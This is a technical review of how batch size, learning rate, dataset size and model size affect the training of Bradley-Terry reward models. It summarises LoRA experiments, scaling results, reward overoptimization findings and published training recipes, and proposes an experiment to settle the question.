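Teams that lack the memory for a large batch often can't fit training of every weight either, so they use LoRA. LoRA freezes the weight matrices and trains an adapter for each one, which is the product BA of two much smaller matrices. The inner dimension of this product, called the rank, sets the number of trainable weights.

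Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with LoRA for one pass over 100,000 mathematics examples. They tried nine batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate at each. Accuracy still varied by more than 10% between batch sizes, so tuning the learning rate did not make them interchangeable. The smallest batch was not always the best. In a single-seed test, the best learning rate first rose with batch size and then fell, as Li and colleagues predict for Adam.

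To separate batch size from the number of updates, Lee and Lee also trained every batch size for 200 updates. Larger batches then did better, up to a point, because they used more data. The decline at large batch sizes in the one-pass test was therefore at least partly due to too few updates. Removing warmup made little difference, but removing learning rate decay lowered accuracy by about 5%.

The best batch size hardly depended on the LoRA rank or whether the model had 7 or 13 billion parameters, but larger datasets allowed larger batches. Lee and Lee suggest choosing the batch size on a small model with a low rank and the full dataset. Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments because they calculate the noise scale for labels unrelated to the inputs, so the true gradient is zero and the result mostly reflects the number of examples.

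Very large batches also worsened results in other LoRA experiments. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached about 20% accuracy on mathematics problems at batch sizes up to 128, but accuracy declined from 256 upward even with a tuned learning rate. In Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), both LoRA and full fine-tuning reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes on 10,000 reasoning examples. As the batch grew, LoRA's loss rose more than full fine-tuning's, and a higher rank did not help.

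LoRA also needs its own learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. Early evidence suggested a factor of about 15 for runs of under roughly 100 updates. The matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and a short run spends more of its time in this slow phase. At a batch size of 512, the run of 64,000 comparisons has only 125 updates, close to that range. All of these LoRA experiments trained models to generate text, so the best batch size for a LoRA reward model could be quite different.

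## How reward models improve with more comparisons and larger models

Using larger batches without reducing the number of updates requires more comparisons. How much the extra comparisons help depends on the metric. Most experiments on dataset size keep the batch size fixed, so larger datasets also bring more updates, and few of these experiments separate the effect of more data from that of more updates.

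### About one point of accuracy per doubling

In 2022, the developers of an early chatbot trained seven reward models, with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, for one pass each. On about 96,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful response, accuracy on held-out pairs roughly followed

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The developers did not state the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the data adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 percentage point, and doubling the model size adds about 0.5. With base 10, doubling the data would add only 0.45 points. The natural logarithm is the more likely reading, and it matches a result for another task. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite an estimate of 1.1% per doubling for comparisons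 of summaries, up to 65,000 of them.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because annotator disagreement limits accuracy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, a model that predicted every preference probability exactly would match a single label between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

The trend also did not hold on other data. When the same developers trained on comparisons of summaries, the learning curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. They suspected this was related to the 6-billion-parameter model that had written the summaries, but did not test it.

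### Is there a minimum number of comparisons?

Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show how well a reward model works as an optimization target. Measuring that with human annotators is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, always in favor of the response with the higher gold score. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against each one, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

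The gold score rose at first and then fell, as stronger optimization increasingly exploited the small model's errors. For best-of-N sampling, the curve followed

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen responses have moved from the language model's usual ones. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), so halving β at the same α doubles the highest gain. In these experiments β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, which means that larger reward models withstood more optimization.

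More comparisons also raised the gold score, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the amount of data affects α and β. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models needed nearly as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past this point, although some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted that finding.

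A threshold like this could mean that the models had too few comparisons or made too few updates. At a batch size of 64, one pass over 2,000 comparisons contains only 31 updates. Gao and colleagues tested this by making four passes over the same data, which did not change the gold score. One pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better score, so the models in their setup needed more comparisons rather than more updates.

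### Four datasets compared

Shen and colleagues trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets, which held between 30,000 and 200,000 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset generally rose with more data. The gain was largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where accuracy rose by an average of 2.4% to 4.7% with each doubling of the data, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling than the smaller ones, perhaps because they could judge more of the pairs correctly before training.

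On RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning, more data from the same source usually did not help and sometimes hurt. SafeRLHF was the best dataset for the safety questions, and 10,000 of its comparisons did better than 140,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback was the best source for chat at every size. Extra comparisons from one source mostly teach a model more about that source, so a gain on held-out pairs from the same source may not appear elsewhere.

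### Fifteen million pairs from StackExchange

Wang and colleagues avoided the cost of annotation by using votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each question, they drew two answers with different net votes and treated the one with more as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass, all with the same learning rate and batch size. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 tests, none of which came from StackExchange.

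The tests fell into three groups. Adversarial tests contained well-written responses with errors, omissions or irrelevant content. Objective tests had a verifiable answer, such as a correct program or solution. Subjective tests used the preferences of crowdworkers, trained annotators or GPT-4.

| Model size | Adversarial tests | Objective tests | Subjective tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | loss falls as a power law | no improvement on any test | no downward trend |
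| 7 billion | loss falls as a power law | weak fall on two tests, rise on harder ones | no downward trend |
| 72 billion | loss falls as a power law | loss falls on all tests | no downward trend |

On objective tests, the benefit of more data depended on model size. A team that tested only a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have concluded that extra comparisons did not help reward models judge code and mathematics.

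Style seems to partly explain the flat results on subjective tests. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length, choosing correctly on 82% of the validation pairs in which people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same on the first group and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data on the second. As the models stopped favoring length, they agreed less with crowdworkers and GPT-4, whose choices depend more on it. Adjusting for length and formatting put the 72-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but the loss still did not improve with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that other conflicts of taste remain.

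The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs until about 12.6 million, then dropped suddenly as the gradient briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. Memorization is an unlikely cause because the model had not seen the pairs before. But they show the drop in only one run, at around update 1,260 of 1,536, and a change in the mix of data at that point could cause a similar drop. Repeating the run with the pairs in a different order would help distinguish the two explanations.

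Forum votes can also make scarce human comparisons go further. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three preference datasets of different sizes and compared them with models that had skipped the StackExchange stage. They then used each 7-billion-parameter reward model to choose the best of 64 responses to the questions in Arena Hard, a test that a language model grades:

| Comparisons used for fine-tuning | Without StackExchange stage | With StackExchange stage |
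|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

The smallest dataset with the extra stage did better than 100,000 comparisons without it. The three datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the table can't show exactly how many votes are equivalent to one annotation.

### How much reward the data can support

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much any program can gain from a given number of comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of them are relevant to a new prompt. The data provide no information about other responses, so the program can at best choose the top one of about 2pM candidates. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ√(2 log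 n) above the average, which leads to the limit

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, and it appears because a program that must stay close to the original language model can't always choose the best known response. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset and a procedure whose gain grows at nearly this rate, including with noisy Bradley-Terry labels. Assuming independent rewards is a strong simplification, since a real reward model learns from the text of one response how to score another. The fraction p only roughly represents this kind of generalization.

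To test the formula, they drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, with no response in more than one pair. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled the pairs. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they ran best-of-N sampling on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward across values of N. Choosing N this way requires the gold scores, so a team without them would do slightly worse.

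A curve of the form a + b√log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation between training set sizes with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a straight line in M explained only 57% of the variation and a curve in √M explained 80%. Curves in log M and √log M explained 99.0% and 99.2%, too close to tell which fits better. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, statistical tests favored √log M over log M. The experiment gives strong evidence that returns diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

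If the gain is proportional to √log M, a 500-fold increase in data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, multiplies the gain by √(12.61/6.40), or about 1.4. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million comparisons, would add only 22%, and doubling the data from 300,000 would add 2.7%. These ratios describe the theory when data is the limiting factor. The fitted curves also have a constant a, so their ratios would differ somewhat.

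The rule also helps in choosing how hard to optimize. If K is much larger than log(pM), optimization risks exploiting errors in the reward model, and if K is much smaller, it leaves some of the possible gain unused. K should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-N sampling, K is roughly log N − 1, so by this rule a team with twice as many comparisons can use about twice as large an N.

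Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest training set allowed only one update, while the largest allowed 500. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, that single update could change each weight by only about 0.00001. The weak results with the smallest training sets may therefore be partly due to too few updates, and not just too little data. Training on the same 600 comparisons in batches of 8 or 32 would show how much the number of updates matters.

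Each batch also contained 300 comparisons from each of only two prompts. If gradients from the same prompt had an average correlation of 0.1, a batch of 600 would be equivalent to about 19 independent comparisons under the cluster formula. The actual correlation is unknown, but the batches were probably much noisier than batches of 600 independent comparisons would be.

### Model size and the source of the data

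*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes models trained on a dataset even larger than the StackExchange one. Its developers collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after a selection process. People checked a small portion, language models labeled more pairs using these checked examples as a guide, and reward models helped filter the rest. The following are scores for the versions based on Qwen3:

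| Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| 1.7 billion | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| 4 billion | 93.4 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| 8 billion | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |

The average score rises with each increase in model size, but by less each time. From 4 to 8 billion parameters, the RewardBench score barely changes while the score on the harder RewardBench 2 rises by 2.7 points, so an easy test may not show the benefit of a larger model. Because its training data was better and more plentiful, the 1.7-billion-parameter version beat the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8.

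Parameter count only roughly predicts a reward model's quality, even when the training data stay the same. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 language models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on one preference dataset and searched for the best learning rate for each. Among models of similar size, the best scored up to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3 model that developers usually choose. Earlier training also mattered. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 72.9, while one built on a version already fine-tuned on example responses scored 84.2.

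The source of the comparisons can matter as much as their number. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its RewardBench score was 84.4 with StackExchange, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. At one point per doubling of the data, closing the 15.4-point gap between Quora and StackExchange would take about 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times as much data.

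### Why accuracy, loss and reward scale differently

Accuracy depends only on whether the preferred response gets the higher score, while the Bradley-Terry loss also depends on the margin between the scores. Suppose annotators prefer one response 90% of the time. A model that predicts 90% has an expected loss of 0.33. If 30% of its training labels had been flipped at random, the best fit to those labels would be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. The model would still rank the pair correctly, but its expected loss on clean labels would rise to 0.48.

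Shen and colleagues saw this pattern when they flipped labels on purpose. The predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, while accuracy fell fairly little until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels. At 30%, models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. This measure makes the models look more robust than they are, because random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would keep 71% of a best accuracy of 70%. Flipping labels also corrected some of the overconfidence of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, so its predicted probabilities were closer to how often it was right.

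Loss can also get worse while accuracy improves. If a model becomes more confident on all comparisons, a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small improvements, since the loss on a mistake grows with the margin. Doubling all scores changes the loss but not the accuracy or the best-of-N choices.

The true reward from best-of-N sampling depends on how well the reward model ranks the best candidates, which are rare in ordinary test pairs. Suppose that true rewards and model scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, and best-of-N sampling achieves a fraction r of the gain in true reward that perfect scores would give. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.71 increases accuracy from 67% to 75% but increases this gain by 41%.

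In this simple case, more optimization never lowers the true reward. But Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so their reward models must have made worse errors on extreme responses than on typical ones. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the training data. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of the combination of model size and data that produced that loss.

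In the StackExchange experiment, the best amount of training depended on the test. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose among 256 responses, its results on Alpaca Eval, another test graded by a language model, peaked after 0.6 million pairs, while its results on Arena Hard improved until 10 million. Arena Hard's grading instructions call for concise answers. Alpaca Eval's do not, and scores on that test rose with response length. The early peak also came at about update 60, while the learning rate was still warming up.

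*RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate strongly with results from best-of-N sampling but are a less complete guide to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, results can drop significantly if the reward model comes from a different line of models than the language model it trains, even if the reward model has a high test score.

### Repeated passes over the same comparisons

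When comparisons are scarce, a second pass over them provides more updates without new data, but the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. *Command A* reports that its reward model collapsed on a second pass and attributes this to memorization. It instead used two stages of training on different data, first about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then about 350,000 of higher quality. Gao and colleagues saw neither harm nor benefit from four passes. *RewardBench 2* found that more than one pass could help, contrary to common advice.

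Label noise may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues used labels that always matched the gold score, so a model that memorized them would learn no wrong preferences. Human labelers disagree with each other, so a model that fits every label exactly also fits the noise. Larger models can memorize more, which might be why a commercial reward model degraded more than the small ones in the 2022 experiment.

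The number of updates in the first pass probably also affects whether a second pass helps. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on 7,000 comparisons, one pass at their batch size gave about 55 updates. In a run that short, a second pass could help just because the weights have not moved far enough. A smaller batch or a higher learning rate might then work as well without training on any label twice. Wang and colleagues made at least two passes over each dataset and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. This lets a team try another pass and keep the earlier model if the new one is worse.

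### The cost of an inefficient batch

These scaling results allow a rough estimate of how much a poor batch size would hurt a reward model. In the 2018 theory of gradient noise, a batch as large as the noise scale makes half as much progress per comparison as a very small one, which is roughly like discarding half the dataset. That would lower accuracy by about one percentage point under the 2022 formula, and it would reduce the reward gain at 300,000 comparisons by about 2.8% under the √log M rule. A batch nine times the noise scale would be like keeping a tenth of the data, which would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points and the reward gain by about 10%.

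The smaller of these drops in accuracy would be hard to detect. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of test pairs alone. Variation between random seeds would add to that error. A researcher who compares single runs at two batch sizes could therefore easily miss that one of them wastes half the comparisons.

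## What experiments on reward model batch size show

The most direct test of batch size on a reward model found that larger batches always did better, but the runs with larger batches also trained on more data. Few experiments have held the number of comparisons fixed, and their results give little support for batches in the thousands unless the dataset is very large.

### Sixteen times the batch, sixteen times the data

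In an appendix to *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on StackExchange pairs for 256 updates at each of several batch sizes from 2,500 to 40,000. Larger batches consistently gave better results, and performance was still improving at 40,000. They concluded that preference modeling is difficult and benefits from the more accurate loss estimates of large batches. Because their data was limited, they used 10,000 pairs per batch in the main runs, which lasted 1,536 updates.

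Over 256 updates, the smallest batches covered 640,000 pairs and the largest covered 10.24 million. The 2018 theory predicts that larger batches do better under these conditions for any loss, because each update is less noisy and the comparison doesn't adjust for the extra data. The result would probably be the same for next-token prediction, so it doesn't show that preference modeling especially needs large batches.

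The experiment does contain a hint about the noise scale. The theory gives the following progress per update, as a share of the maximum:

| Noise scale (comparisons) | Batch of 2,500 | Batch of 10,000 | Batch of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 91% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

The visible improvement up to a batch size of 40,000 suggests a noise scale in the thousands or higher, because batch size would hardly have mattered in this range if the noise scale were 100. This assumes a well-chosen learning rate at every batch size.

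Even with a noise scale of 10,000, such large batches would not be justified on a fixed dataset, because one pass over 640,000 pairs would be worth about 51 noiseless updates at a batch size of 2,500 and only 13 at 40,000. Wang and colleagues seem to allow for this trade-off, since they typically used batches of 2,048 for smaller datasets. On 800,000 pairs, that gives about 390 updates instead of 80.

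The existing runs may already contain a fairer comparison. The learning rate stayed constant after a warmup of about 26 updates, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run is nearly equivalent to a shorter run. The run with batches of 10,000 had used 640,000 pairs by update 64, as many as the run with batches of 2,500 used in total. Comparing the test losses at those two points would show which batch size gave the lower loss for the same amount of data. The comparison would not work for batches of 40,000, because that run reached 640,000 pairs during warmup.

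### How much the learning rate mattered

Wang and colleagues don't say whether they retuned the learning rate for each batch size. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, rates of 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ gave similar final performance, with the middle rate slightly better. The square-root rule would raise the rate fourfold between batches of 2,500 and 40,000, well within that tenfold range. If they didn't retune, that probably didn't change which batch size performed best, provided that the learning rate matters equally little at every batch size.

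A rate that wasted half the pairs would lower accuracy by only about one point, so rates with similar final performance may still differ in efficiency.

### The same batch in tokens and in labels

Measured in tokens, a batch of 10,000 pairs is large by the standards of language modeling. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per pair, the batch holds 20 million tokens, and the main run processed about 31 billion in total. For 30 billion tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 1.9 million tokens in the version that later papers quote, or 1.5 million with the corrected coefficient. The batch was therefore 10 to 13 times the critical size. If the pairs were half as long, it would still be 7 to 9 times the critical size.

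The same batch looks small when measured in labels. It holds 10,000 labels, and the whole run uses 15.4 million. If each label counts as one token in the corrected formula, the critical batch size is about 42,000 labels, four times the batch that Wang and colleagues used.

The two figures differ by a factor of more than 50, and neither is a real estimate. Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on 1.7 to 25 billion tokens, so 15.4 million labels is less than a hundredth of the smallest amount they used. The coefficient in the formula also reflects the noise in next-token gradients, whereas a reward model starts from a trained language model and minimizes a different loss.

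### A fitted batch size for a Bradley-Terry loss

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, fitted a batch size formula to experiments with a pairwise loss. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model on comparisons that need no annotators. For each comparison, one language model continues a text twice and a second model continues it once. One of the first model's continuations serves as a reference. The reward model scores each of the other two continuations alongside this reference, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains it to give the first model's continuation the higher score.

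To choose the batch size, Dou and colleagues first searched for the best learning rate at a batch size of 256, using models with 100 to 924 million parameters and datasets of different sizes. They then tried batch sizes from 128 to 1,024 and changed the learning rate in proportion. For each combination of model and dataset, they fitted a curve to the validation loss and took the batch size at its lowest point. The results led to the formula

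B = 31.9 × N^0.069 × D^0.53

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula matches the batch sizes they report to within about 4% if N is in millions and D in billions. With both in millions, the units they state for their learning rate formula, it would give about 79,000 for the smaller POLAR model instead of the reported 1,940.

The formula takes D as an input, so this comparison holds the amount of data fixed. Making the model eight times as large raises the best batch size by 16%, while using eight times as much data triples it. This pattern closely resembles language model pretraining, where Schaipp's exponent for the effect of data on the optimal batch size was 0.566, compared with 0.53 here.

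The sizes themselves are less certain. Scaling the learning rate in proportion to the batch size is the rule for SGD. If the square-root rule for Adam is more accurate, the rate was too high at 1,024 and too low at 128. Both errors would make 256, where the rate was tuned, look better than it should and shift the fitted optimum toward it. The final models used batches of 1,940 and 4,343, well outside the range that Dou and colleagues searched.

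As a rough illustration, the formula gives a batch size of about 360 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 31 billion tokens, roughly the size of the main *WorldPM* run. That run used a batch size of 10,000. Annotator disagreement in *WorldPM*'s data could explain part of the difference, since POLAR's labels are always correct about which model wrote which text. But some pairs of models write so similarly that POLAR's labels are still partly unpredictable, and nobody has measured how the noise in the two kinds of data compares.

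### Tests with a fixed number of labels

*RENEW* (2026) reports a case where larger batches clearly hurt. It trains small world models, which predict what happens next in mazes and puzzles, using a Bradley-Terry loss and a budget of 10,000 preference labels. For each starting state, the program generates K predictions and compares the best one with each of the others, so a larger K puts more labels into each update. Raising K from 2 to 8 reduced the number of updates from 156 to 22, which implies that the batch grew from about 64 labels to about 450.

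Having fewer updates hurt more than comparing more candidates helped. A higher learning rate might have reduced the harm, because the weights can't change much in 22 updates. These models are also far smaller than a language model and learn a different task, so the result is best read as a warning about very short runs.

The closest test on human comparisons of text is in an appendix to *ResponseRank*, which varied the number of accumulation steps for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model. The main setting was 16 comparisons per device and 4 accumulation steps, for an effective batch size of 64. Removing ties and long responses left about 5,800 training comparisons, so three passes made roughly 270 updates. The paper reports reasonable performance across a range of settings and says the learning rate and the number of passes had a larger effect.

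This suggests that a team with a few thousand comparisons doesn't need to match a published batch size exactly. However, the test changed one setting at a time, so each number of accumulation steps used the same learning rate. Training for three passes over the data also makes the effect of batch size harder to interpret. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, stopping after two passes instead of three raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 70.9% to 74.2% but lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 52.6 to 51.1. A larger batch means fewer updates, which could limit overfitting much as stopping early does. A larger batch might therefore improve one score and worsen the other for reasons unrelated to gradient noise.

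*ResponseRank* also found that the makeup of a batch can matter even when its size stays the same. Its rankings put comparisons with different levels of annotator agreement into the same batch. Training with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on these batches instead of random ones raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by 0.9 points, possibly because each batch had a more even mix of clear and disputed comparisons, which would reduce gradient noise. The change on RewardBench 2 was too small to distinguish from chance.

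Experiments on DPO would be only indirect evidence about reward model batch size. DPO scores a response by adding up, over its tokens, how much more likely the trained model makes each token than the original model did. Every token therefore contributes directly to the gradient, and longer responses can produce larger gradients. A reward model's score comes from a single hidden state, so the two methods could have quite different noise scales on the same comparisons.

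### Batch sizes and update counts in published recipes

Recipes differ much more in batch size than in the number of updates. The token counts in this table assume 1,000 tokens per text, and for POLAR they count the reference twice because the model reads it with each candidate:

| Recipe | Comparisons per update | Tokens per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ResponseRank* | 64 | 0.13 million | about 270 |
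| Dou and colleagues, fine-tuning on human rankings | 320 | 1.3 million | about 470 |
| Aouad and colleagues, largest run | 600 | 1.2 million | 500 |
| InstructGPT | up to 2,304 | up to 0.58 million | about 500 |
| Wang and colleagues, main runs | 10,000 | 20 million | 1,536 |
| Dou and colleagues, pretraining, 1.8 billion parameters | 1,940 | 7.8 million | over 26,000 |
| Dou and colleagues, pretraining, 7 billion parameters | 4,343 | 17 million | over 44,000 |

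The last two update counts are lower bounds, calculated from the maximum length of the texts. InstructGPT's token count is low relative to its number of comparisons because each response appears in up to eight comparisons.

Excluding POLAR's pretraining, batch sizes in the table vary by a factor of more than 150, while the number of updates varies by a factor of less than six. Developers with more data seem to use it mostly for larger batches. This roughly matches the fitted formulas, but the reason could also be convenience, since larger batches keep more GPUs busy.

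Many recipes offer no evidence about batch size because their developers tuned only other settings. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) kept the batch size at 128 and tried five learning rates for a 3-billion-parameter reward model; 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) used 256 in every run while searching over learning rates, the number of frozen layers and the wording of instructions. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) took most of its settings from earlier work and made five passes over the data in batches of 32. A team that copies one of these batch sizes should also copy its learning rate, because the developers either chose the rate for that batch size or inherited both.

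### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would be to train the same model on the same comparisons at several batch sizes. In one pass over 64,000 comparisons, batches of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 would give 4,000, 1,000, 250 and about 62 updates. Each comparison should come from a different prompt, because comparisons that share a prompt can have correlated gradients, which make a batch noisier than an equally large batch of independent comparisons. Warmup and learning rate decay should take up the same fraction of every run.

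The learning rate needs a separate search at each batch size, over a range wide enough that the best value never falls at the edge. Adam's β₂ should also change with the batch size. Without these adjustments, the experiment would mostly show which batch size suits the default settings.

The differences may be small. If the noise scale is 1,000, the four runs would make as much progress as 63, 60, 51 and 32 noiseless updates. The first run would make about twice as much progress as the last, which is worth roughly one point of accuracy. *ResponseRank* reports a standard deviation between seeds of 1.4 points on held-out comparisons and 2.7 points on RewardBench 2. At those levels, detecting a one-point difference with 80% probability would take about 31 seeds per batch size on the first test and 115 on the second. Using the same training set, test set and seeds for every batch size should reduce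 these numbers. Measuring the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out comparisons as well as accuracy would also help.

Final performance on a fixed dataset shows which batch size to use, but estimating the critical batch size requires a second set of runs. Each of these should continue until the held-out loss reaches a target, with more comparisons available for the larger batches. The runs could use a constant learning rate with averaged weights, as Zhang and colleagues did. The hyperbola from the 2018 theory can then be fitted to the number of updates and examples each run needed.

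The program should also estimate the noise scale at several points during these runs, using gradients measured before clipping. If the estimates predict the critical batch size to within a factor of two or three, other teams could measure the noise scale on their own data instead of repeating the whole experiment. In OLMo's pretraining, the estimate was too low by several orders of magnitude, so it could well fail here too.

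Repeating the test with artificial labels would show whether annotator disagreement causes the noise. A large reward model could label every pair twice, once with Bradley-Terry noise and once without, as Aouad and colleagues did. The theory predicts a larger critical batch size with the noisy labels. If large batches still did better than small ones on the same number of comparisons, after a full learning rate search, that would support Wang and colleagues' conclusion and contradict the theory.

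The first part of the experiment would take about three days on one GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 1-billion-parameter model for one pass over 64,000 comparisons of 2,000 tokens each takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about half an hour on that GPU. Testing five learning rates for each of the four batch sizes, then running 30 seeds at each batch size's best rate, would make 140 runs. *RewardBench 2* describes a sweep of similar size, with 120 reward models trained on different data, starting models and learning rates.
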